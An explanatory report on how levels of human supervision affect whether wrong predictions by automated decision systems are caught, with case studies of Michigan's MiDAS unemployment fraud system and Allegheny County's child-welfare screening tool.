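# Levels of human supervision in AI decision support, and how full automation can hide wrong predictions

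## Levels of supervision and how a wrong prediction goes undetected

AI decision support is software that makes a prediction about a case to help a person or an organisation decide what to do about it. Hospitals use it to find patients who may be about to get worse, benefit agencies to find claims that may be fraudulent, and banks to screen payments. A system's supervision level is how much a person sees and decides before and after a prediction takes effect. This varies widely. Staff may confirm every prediction, look only at low-confidence ones, check a sample some weeks later, or never look at all. The supervision level greatly affects what happens to wrong predictions. Some, called undetected errors, take effect without anyone who could correct them learning that they are wrong.

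### Predictions and decisions

Suppose a customer who lives in Leeds buys a camera in Lisbon, and within a second the bank's model estimates an 85% probability of fraud. That estimate is the prediction. The decision is what the bank does next: let the payment through, block it, or text the customer and wait for an answer. A rule such as "block anything above 80%" turns the prediction into a decision. However accurate the model is, someone at the bank has to choose that rule by weighing the losses from stolen cards against the embarrassment of customers whose genuine payments are blocked.

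So the prediction and the decision can fail separately. If the customer did buy the camera, a bank that blocked the payment turned a wrong prediction into a wrong decision, while a bank that sent a text only took a minute of the customer's time. A single probability is hard to call wrong, because about 15 in every 100 payments scored as 85% likely to be fraud should be genuine if the model's probabilities are accurate. But the system's label for one payment, "fraud" or "not fraud", can be wrong, and supervision is mostly about catching wrong labels.

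*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for a head scan. The AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reads the images and decides on treatment. The paper adds a second layer of people above them, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, the slow change in a model's performance. The clinician can act in time to help the patient being scanned, which the safety officer usually cannot do, but the safety officer may notice a fault that no single scan would show.

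### From silent running to full automation

At the most cautious level, silent running, the model makes predictions on live cases and the system stores them, but nobody who decides those cases sees them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sepsis model that runs in the background of a hospital's electronic records system while clinicians work without its scores. Staff later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. This comparison gets harder once the model goes live, because its alerts prompt treatment and treatment changes outcomes. The model can then appear less accurate because its alerts are helping patients.

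With a human in the loop, a person must review or confirm every prediction before it takes effect. In a hospital, for example, a clinician reads each alert before anyone orders a test. Reviewing only doubtful cases takes less staff time. The system acts by itself when the model's confidence is high and passes the other cases to staff, sometimes without a prediction. Withholding a prediction and leaving the decision to a person is called abstention, and the share of cases for which the system gives a prediction is called its coverage.

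With a human on the loop, predictions take effect automatically while a person monitors them and can step in. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a model that starts outreach to patients under a fixed protocol, with clinical staff looking at flagged or sampled cases afterwards. They ask whether staff detect errors while correction is still possible. If not, the staff are doing retrospective review, checking decisions after they have taken effect, usually on a sample. Retrospective review can sometimes repair a case, and it measures how often the system errs, but it does not prevent errors in the cases it examines. Under full automation, predictions take effect without anyone reviewing individual cases.

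Authors use these labels loosely. The system that Poursoltan and colleagues call automated still sends some cases to staff under fixed criteria. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke remark in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that fully automated systems typically need overseers too, though not at every decision. A "fully automated" system may therefore still involve a lot of human work. Poursoltan and colleagues also expect confirmation by a person to remain the right long-term arrangement for many uses, so not every system should move to full automation.

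### What the person learns

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out the ten-level scale that most later work cites, which they developed for the remote control of underwater vehicles. Most readers know their three-page table in a condensed version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It presents all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.

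At levels 7 to 10 the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. At level 7 the computer always reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only if the person asks, at level 9 only if its own rules call for a report, and at level 10 it ignores the person. A wrong action does the same immediate damage at all four levels, but somebody is less likely to hear about it as the level rises.

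At level 5, a person confirms every case. At levels 6 and 7, a person monitors the system and can step in; the system gives notice before it acts at level 6 and afterward at level 7. At level 8, the system acts alone and keeps a log that people can check. Level 9 is the exception report, in which the system alerts staff when it detects something unusual. This can miss errors, because a model that makes a wrong prediction with high confidence does not flag the case as unusual and sends no alert.

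A system that sends only doubtful cases to a human reviewer has no single place on the scale. The title of the original table limits the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", so the system may operate at level 5 for one payment and level 10 for the next. A manager who assures the public that there is a human in the loop may be describing only the payments handled at level 5.

Johnson and colleagues deny that the levels run in order from less machine power to more. A computer that narrows the options to three leaves the choice to the person, but it still holds much of the power if the person has no other way to learn what the options were. They also point out that level 6 has the computer inform the person in time to stop it, yet the table contains no stop function. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and doubt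 that such scales predict much about how people perform in complex workplaces. That seems a fair objection to choosing a level in the hope of getting a particular error rate. It is a weaker objection to using the scale to identify who would have received notice of a mistake in a given system.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. At the bank, software collects the payment details and computes the score, a clerk selects the decision, and software blocks the card. The clerk is involved only in the third stage. If the shop's terminal transmits the wrong country code, the model scores the payment using the wrong country, the clerk's screen displays that country,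 and the clerk confirms the block even after checking the evidence carefully. To catch the error, the clerk needs a source of information that does not depend on the terminal's data.

Designers can also automate more than they meant to. Holmberg and colleagues argue that many tools meant to support a decision take over the analysis. The person works backwards from the system's answer to see whether it makes sense, instead of working the case out. Some researchers have tried making people record their own judgement before they see the prediction. Holmberg and colleagues doubt that this fully solves the problem, since the person still has to make sense of a finished output.

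### Errors that people could have caught

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence against it. It leads to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the clerk blocks the camera payment although a note on the file records that the customer rang last week about a trip to Portugal. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a thief makes a string of small purchases, the model scores each one low, and a clerk who would have recognised the pattern never opens the account.

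*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, links automation bias to both sorts of error when decision aids are imperfect. It also examines complacency, in which people monitor an automated task less closely when manual tasks compete for their attention. Both expert and naive participants showed complacency, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Assigning an experienced person to supervise an AI therefore gives an organisation less protection than it may expect, particularly if that person has other work to do.

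The level of supervision affects which mistakes people can make. A reviewer who must confirm every prediction can make errors of both omission and commission. When staff see only the doubtful cases, omission is built into the design, because nobody has a chance to notice an error in a case the model predicted with high confidence.

Much of this was familiar in process plants and on flight decks forty years ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Drawing on studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge noted that people can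 write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer who clicks "confirm" hundreds of times a day can approve predictions without noticing what they say.

Bainbridge's point about slow faults bears most directly on hidden errors. A controller might hold the liquid in a tank at a constant level while a small leak grows. It opens the inlet valve a little further as the leak worsens, so the gauge reading stays normal, and the operator learns of the leak when the valve can open no further. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes that would reveal it, so the trend becomes apparent only once it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor for unusual movements themselves. For the tank, that would mean an alarm on the valve's position as well as on the liquid level.

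Lee and Seppelt describe a related failure in *Human Factors in Automation Design*. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite positioning signal, and its navigation system switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The electronic chart still showed the ship on its intended course while the ship drifted many miles away from it, and nothing on the chart indicated that the quality of its data had deteriorated sharply. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours and did not act on contrary evidence from nearby boats, lights on the shore and the colour of the water over the shoals. The ship ran aground.

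Prediction models have the same weakness as that chart. A score of 85% looks the same whether the model computed it from good data or from a field that somebody recently renamed. A valve eventually reaches the end of its travel, but a model can keep producing plausible scores from broken inputs indefinitely.

How often people override the system's recommendation does not, by itself, show whether the model is right. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that few edits to an AI's output may reflect accuracy or too little scrutiny. Frequent disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The researchers cite a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the discrepancies between the models and the human abstractors, the AI was correct and the human had made the error. Someone has to review the disputed cases to establish who was right.

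### An illustrative count

Some invented figures show how much the supervision level can matter. A system makes 10,000 predictions, and 300 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong predictions they see. The 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence contain half of the errors, so low confidence is an informative but far from perfect sign of error.

| Arrangement | Predictions a person sees | Errors among them | Errors stopped in time | Errors that take effect | Of these, never seen by anyone |
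|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case confirmed | 10,000 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Least confident fifth reviewed | 2,000 | 150 | 90 | 210 | 150 |
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Full automation with a random 2% audit afterwards | 200 | about 6 | 0 | 300 | about 294 |

If *E* is the number of errors, *s* the share of them that reviewers see in time and *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, then *E*(1 − *sc*) errors take effect. Here *E* is 300 and *c* is 0.6. When reviewers must confirm every case, *s* is 1 and 120 errors take effect. When they review only the doubtful fifth, *s* is 0.5 and 210 errors take effect. Reviewers see 60 of those 210 but miss them. The other 150 are among the 8,000 predictions that the model is confident about, and they would take effect even if reviewers caught every error they saw.

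Confirming everything looks clearly better on these numbers, but the comparison depends on reviewers being equally alert in both arrangements, which is doubtful. A reviewer who confirms everything meets an error about once in 33 cases, while one who sees only the doubtful fifth meets an error about once in 13 and has a fifth of the workload. If the catch rate under full confirmation fell from 60% to 30%, 210 errors would pass, the same number as when reviewers see only the doubtful fifth, and the organisation would be paying for five times as much reviewing.

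Reviewers can also overturn correct predictions. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and bias. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of the correct predictions they see, full confirmation adds 97 new errors to the 120 that reviewers missed, for a total of 217. Reviewing only the doubtful fifth adds about 19 errors to the 210 that remained, for a total of about 229. The advantage of full confirmation shrinks from 90 fewer errors to about 12. Whether it has any advantage in a real system depends on how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overturn correct predictions, and an organisation has to measure both rates.

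The audit would instead give a rough estimate of how often the system is wrong. Its 200 cases would contain about six errors, though chance could easily make that three or nine, and it would not identify the other 294. If the auditors share the reviewers' 60% catch rate, they will find fewer than four of the six on average and report an error rate near 1.8% when the true rate is 3%.

A less obvious drawback of full confirmation is that a person has approved each of the 120 errors that remain. The decision record stores what the system received, predicted and showed, and what was done. Anyone who opens it later will see that the prediction and the human confirmation agree, and may consider the matter settled. The records of the 150 unseen errors under partial review don't give this false reassurance, because they contain no human confirmation.

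For every wrong prediction, the first question is who could have seen the error. A name on an approval form does not show that the person could have. Gaube and colleagues hold that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it, and that people who carry the responsibility without that power provide only an illusion of human control. The second question is what would reveal the error, such as a complaint, an appeal, a second reader, an audit or the eventual outcome. These often reveal only one type of error. A customer whose card the bank has blocked will ring within minutes, but a thief whose payment went through will not, and that error goes unnoticed until the cardholder reads a statement. The last question is how late the error was discovered and whether anyone could still put things right.

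## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, 2013 to 2015

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to accuse people of fraud, fine them and start collecting the money, usually without an employee looking at the evidence. The state later reviewed 62,784 of these fraud findings and reversed about 70% of them.

The software, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), applied rules written by the agency and was not a learned model. In December 2020, ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*). Two contractors on the project had argued that automated adjudication was a "myth" because the software used no AI. The judge answered that the claimants were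 complaining about rigid rules, whatever the technology. The difference between rules and a learned model matters for supervision mainly because a rule gives no confidence score, so the agency could not have sent the least confident fifth of the findings to staff.

Carr traces the project to the recession of 2008 in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. By 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The state requested bids for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

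### From a flag to a seized tax refund

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had declared while drawing benefits, and flagged mismatches. Some mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility depended on weekly earnings, so the agency sometimes spread a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks. Suppose a roofer earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no wages for the other nine. The pay averages $400 a week over the 13 weeks, so the roofer appears to have concealed $400 in each of those nine weeks. Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice that listed her wages as exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

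After a flag, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If they didn't reply, the rules required a finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. Intent separates fraud from a mistake, but as the District Court noted, nothing in the program could determine whether someone had meant to mislead the agency.

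The software usually issued its findings at night. It then sent notices and a bill for the overpayment, plus a penalty of twice that amount if the overpayment was below $500 and four times if it was above. Patti Jo Cahoo, another claimant, had an overpayment of $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. If no appeal arrived within 30 days, the software sent a demand for payment. If the person did not pay, it had the federal and state tax authorities intercept their tax refund. If that did not cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages.

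### Three sets of figures

The agency finished its first review in late 2016. It covered 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 20,965 of them (93%) turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, so this first review covered fewer than half of them. Later accounts, including Carr's, often treat 93% as the error rate of the whole system.

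The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. It published midway figures in May 2017 and final figures that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The final review covered findings that nobody had appealed.

| Review | How the agency had reached the findings | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
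|---|---|---|---|
| First, December 2016 | By computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Midway, May 2017 | By computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the 40,195 findings in the final review include all 22,427 from the first, reviewers reversed about three-quarters of the remaining findings, a somewhat smaller share than in the first review.

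The error rate was 85% for cases the computer resolved alone and 44% for cases sent to an investigator. Investigators may not account for the difference, because the two groups of cases probably differed from the start. The agency says the computer resolved the 40,195 cases "based on available information". Its questionnaire used the same phrase to describe what would happen if people did not answer. Many of the automated findings were therefore probably defaults against people who never replied, and not replying is very weak evidence of fraud.

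The agency's counts also don't measure how many wrong accusations its investigators caught. Both groups contain only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so the 22,589 cases exclude any claimant an investigator cleared. Suppose investigators received 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were wrong. If they upheld the 150 sound ones and cleared 732 of the wrong ones, they would have caught 86% of the errors, but 118 of the remaining 268 findings would still be wrong, giving the published reversal rate of 44%. The rate would be the same if 44% of the accusations were wrong to begin with and the investigators cleared nobody.

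The standard of proof had changed too. After MiDAS had made its findings, the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging of quarterly wages. Reviewers then reversed findings based on averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Such a reversal means that the agency could not support its accusation, though the claimant may still have reported something incorrectly.

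The agency added that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This deserves some weight, because a MiDAS finding claimed both that the state had overpaid someone and that the person had caused the overpayment on purpose, and the first claim may often have been right. But the second claim made the bill up to five times larger, and the program could not assess it. The agency's explanation also fits poorly with the averaging cases, where the agency lacked the weekly wages needed to tell whether it had overpaid anyone.

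### Errors that staff let through

The midway review shows more about what human involvement achieved, because the agency published its reasons for reversing findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 6,872 of the 14,454 findings were reversed. Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of those reversals, or roughly 4,900 wrong or unsupported findings in cases with some staff involvement.

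An employee who opened the roofer's file would have seen $400 of wages in each week of the claim. The employee would have needed a payslip or a call to the employer to discover that the roofer had earned nothing in those weeks. The bank clerk who sees the wrong country on the screen also needs outside information to discover the error.

Averaging was the agency's policy, so "automation bias" does not quite describe this. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended averaging for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. An employee who knew that the weekly wages were averages could still have been following instructions. Staff who decided fraud cases by hand used the same decision rules as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a fraud finding whether a person or the computer closed the case. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who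 ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded".

The agency's staff had once limited fraud accusations. CSG urged the agency to reverse a culture in which employees were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. It also proposed that an examiner review each decision the system recommended, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override wrong scores, but workers are likely to do so less often if every override requires extra work.

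A person could have prevented the other reversals fairly easily by calling the claimant or reopening the file. In 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the decision and was already in the file. In another 5%, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud.

### Why so few people appealed

Nobody at the agency checked the automated findings, so the accused were best placed to notice an error. They knew whether they had worked in a given week, but they first had to learn of the accusation and understand it well enough to respond.

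The typical questionnaire began, "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim." It gave no reason for the suspicion. It warned of penalties for deliberate misstatements but did not explain that failing to respond would count as fraud. CSG had recommended a clearer title and a statement of the amount at stake, but the agency adopted neither. The fraud notice that followed did not give the grounds either. It stated only that the claimant's actions indicated that they had intentionally misled or concealed information to obtain benefits. A companion notice with the same title and form number did explain the supposed overpayment.

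Many of the questionnaires never reached claimants because the software posted them to online accounts that people had stopped using or mailed them to old addresses. According to a 2018 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, claimants alleged that MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years and so sent questionnaires to people whose benefits had long since ended. Michelle Davison's first notice came back to the agency as undeliverable in November 2014. She gave a new address by phone in December, but the agency never resent the questionnaire, and it issued a fraud finding in January. She testified that she learned of the finding when the IRS intercepted her tax refund.

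A lost letter led to a wrong finding of fraud, because the rules treated a failure to reply as proof of guilt. It also kept the claimant from learning of the finding and disputing it, so an agency that monitored only appeals would not have noticed the error.

The court records also contain evidence that favours the agency. Someone opened Cahoo's online account 22 times in the year between her questionnaire and her fraud finding, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, conceded that she had misreported her wages, though by mistake. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, as published by FindLaw). It reasoned that the agency had sent all four remaining claimants a questionnaire and notices, and had offered several levels of appeal, months or years before it took any money. The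 court held only that no earlier case had clearly established that the supervisors' conduct was unlawful, and did not decide whether the forms were constitutionally adequate.

Appeals caught few errors. They resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, and nobody appealed the other 62,784.

### How the errors came to light

Of the fraud findings that people did appeal, administrative judges upheld only 8%, according to the state auditor's February 2016 report, as summarised in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

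These figures could have been misleading, because people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, and hearings often bring out facts that the agency never had. The agency's decisions generally did poorly on appeal, and judges sided with it in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. Nobody could tell from appeals alone whether the unappealed fraud findings were more accurate, but later reviews showed that the automated ones were wrong nearly as often.

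Agency staff told the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015. She later testified that there had been "a hiccup here or there". In September 2015, the Department of Labor wrote to tell her that an automated system was not allowed to make a fraud determination, and in November it formally found that the practice had broken federal rules. In a second report in April 2016, the state auditor criticised how the agency gathered information and explained its accusations to claimants.

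Switching the system off did not help people it had already accused. In the spring of 2016, Michigan congressman Sander Levin pressed the state to review every fraud finding since automation began and to repay those who had wrongly lost money. He wanted the agency to contact each person itself, and he warned that federal administrative funding was at risk (Michigan Public, 2016). After the 93% figure came out, he asked for a review of the remaining cases too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed in January 2017 (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). Without that second request, the averaging errors in staff-handled cases might have gone uncorrected.

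The stored case files helped to establish who had decided what, in more detail than a single "human involved" label would have allowed. Each file listed the stages of a case and who had completed each one, with "batch" meaning the software. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but Mendyk's file showed "batch" beside the changes that closed her cases, which happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Cole's two cases, employees had opened the file and "batch" had closed it. Davison's file had employees' names beside every entry but one.

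The files were much less useful for explaining why the agency thought someone had committed fraud. According to Carr, lawyers for the accused found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. Bad data may also have contributed. Government Technology reported that appeal rulings and internal documents pointed to a problem in converting records from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe, though officials would neither confirm nor deny it.

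### Refunds and the settlement

From August 2015 the agency required trained staff to make every fraud determination, and to contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, a limit somewhat like European rules on solely automated decisions. A federal settlement in early 2017 addressed the faults that adding a person would not have fixed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and suspend collection while an appeal was pending.

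The reviews led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. Midway through the review of staff-involved cases, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the findings it had reversed. In the rest, it often owed nothing because it had never collected the penalty.

A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, ended in a $20 million settlement. The parties announced it in October 2022, and the court gave final approval in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than ten years after MiDAS went live. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people shared the settlement, although the agency put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The class covered only those who had paid, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to present their side (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20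 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023).

The agency replaced its benefits system with MiUI in November 2026. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that the state wants to automate standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complex claims.

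## Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County

People make every decision at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, whereas Michigan's software could close a case without anyone reading it. For well over a year after August 2016, the hotline's software showed staff wrong risk scores for some of these decisions. Researchers later found that staff had often acted as though they had seen the right score. This is encouraging evidence that people can stop a model's errors, but staff may not have noticed that the scores were wrong.

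### How the hotline uses the score

When someone reports that a child may be neglected, hotline staff either "screen in" the call, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the call. Wrongly screening out a call can leave a child in danger, while wrongly screening one in puts a family through an investigation that may end with the child in foster care. Staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, such as sexual abuse, so staff have a choice mainly in cases of neglect.

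Staff can look up each family in a county data warehouse that holds hundreds of items on past child-welfare cases, arrests, behavioural health and more. Few people could weigh all of that during a shift. An earlier version of Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* reports that, before the county had a tool, staff screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. These figures are evidence of poor staff decisions only if the risk ratings were a good guide to which families needed a visit.

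The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns the warehouse data into a score. The first version, launched in August 2016, had two models. The placement model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years if staff screened the call in. The re-referral model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the call out. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and each score covered 5% of the children in past data.

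Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the household. If one child scored 15 for re-referral and 17 for placement, and no sibling scored higher, the screen showed 17. A placement score of 18 or more for any child produced a "mandatory screen-in" label. Only a supervisor could override the label, and they had to document their reasons.

According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a caseworker gathers information, assesses the risk and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision, so the hotline has a human in the loop for every call. The mandatory label makes it harder to disagree with the tool in one direction than in the other, much as Michigan's consultants had proposed for examiners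 who disagreed with the software.

### Zeros in place of a family's history

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating scores from wrong inputs because some of its live database queries returned zero regardless of the true value. For a mother with three earlier child-welfare cases, the model might therefore have received a count of zero. It still produced an ordinary-looking score between 1 and 20, so the screen showed no sign of the fault.

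Some scores were too high and others too low, presumably because some inputs raise a family's score and others lower it. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Cheng and colleagues report that the fault lasted for the first year and a half, but the county confirmed to the Associated Press that it lasted more than two years (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022).

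### Decisions on wrongly scored calls

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study a situation that would be unethical to create as an experiment. They examined decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, and from August 2016 to December 2017, afterwards. They excluded calls without a score, calls the county had to investigate by law, and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals, each of which could concern several children.

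The researchers had two scores for calls after the launch. The shown score was the one on the screen at the time, and the recomputed score was the one the model gave when the researchers supplied the correct inputs. Staff decisions tracked the recomputed score more closely than the shown score. If staff had followed the tool blindly, their decisions would have tracked the shown score.

Staff did take the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many as it has resources for, but they chose different calls. Of the calls whose recomputed score warranted the mandatory label, they screened in 58% before the launch and 71% after it.

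The clearest result is for scores that were too low, where staff seem to have avoided many omission errors. Among calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with about 30% of the others. They were as likely to screen in a call that should have had the mandatory label as one that did, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low.

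Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all calls shown as mandatory for investigation, and 57% of those that the tool had wrongly shown as mandatory, so they were somewhat more willing to override a wrong label. Not all of the investigations that followed a wrong label were commission errors, because a family with a recomputed score of 17 would not get the label but would still rank as high risk. Below the top scores, the researchers found no clear sign that staff adjusted for overestimates. Perhaps underestimates are easier to spot. A screener who sees three earlier cases in a file has reason to question a low score, but a file with little in it gives no particular reason to doubt a high one.

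The investigators' findings support the staff's choices. Among screened-in calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services to more than half of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that investigators do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. The comparison does not cover calls that staff screened out, because nobody visited those families, and studies of breast cancer screening have the same gap.

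### Why the stored scores mattered

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault, so they could not calculate, for instance, what wrong score the tool would have given a call from 2015. They could study the fault only because the county had stored the inputs the tool received and the scores it showed at the time. Comparing the stored inputs with values looked up afterwards pointed to the false zeros.

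If the county had kept only its case data and recalculated scores whenever an auditor asked, the auditor would have seen correct scores and no trace of a fault. The auditor would also have misread the staff's decisions. A screener who closed a call after seeing an 8 would appear to have ignored a 17, and a screener who overrode a 4 would appear to have followed the tool. A decision record therefore needs to include the score the person saw.

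The two scores can differ without a malfunction, because the facts of a case change and the adult whom staff first identified as the perpetrator may turn out to be someone else. The researchers expected such changes to affect scores less than the zeros did.

Errors in stored data can also mislead researchers who compare the tool's accuracy with that of staff. In April 2022 the county told Cheng and colleagues that they had used the wrong files, and that the number they used to identify each child contained errors. The team reran its analysis on new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). They counted a screen-in as accurate if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. In the first analysis, the tool alone would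 have been right for 51.0% of children, and staff using it were right for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for staff using it. The team withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate.

The override rate depends on the data used. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened out 34% of the calls shown as mandatory. Cheng and colleagues found a rate of 21%, but they counted children instead of calls and used recomputed scores over a slightly longer period.

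### Correcting a score or ignoring it

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people in the loop can guard against a tool's errors. Their test treats the recomputed score as the right answer, but that score is only what the model would have produced if it had worked properly. The placement model predicts a decision by officials and courts, not harm to a child. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, adds in *The Devil is in the Details* that children with the highest score are removed from their homes less than half the time.

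The ACLU also describes a household with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The call concerns the five-year-old, but the eldest child's score makes the whole family high-risk. A screener who closes this call may be right about the danger to the youngest child but would still be counted as departing from the recomputed score. Cheng and colleagues found in interviews that staff aim at different outcomes from those the tool predicts.

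Another difficulty is that the fault did not affect families at random. A false zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is zero, so it mainly affected families with something on record. In a later paper with a nearly identical title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), analysed 23,626 referrals with a regression that controlled for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. With the recomputed score held constant, the odds that staff screened in a call were about 70% higher if the shown score was too low. A lower score can hardly have made staff more worried. These families probably differed in other ways that the regression did not capture, and staff may have responded to those differences without suspecting the score.

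Staff may also have largely ignored middling scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in between. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, and when they disagreed with it, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. If Allegheny's staff did the same, they would have used the file and the caller's account to decide calls scored 11 to 15. The file was correct, so their decisions would have matched the recomputed score even if nobody had noticed an error.

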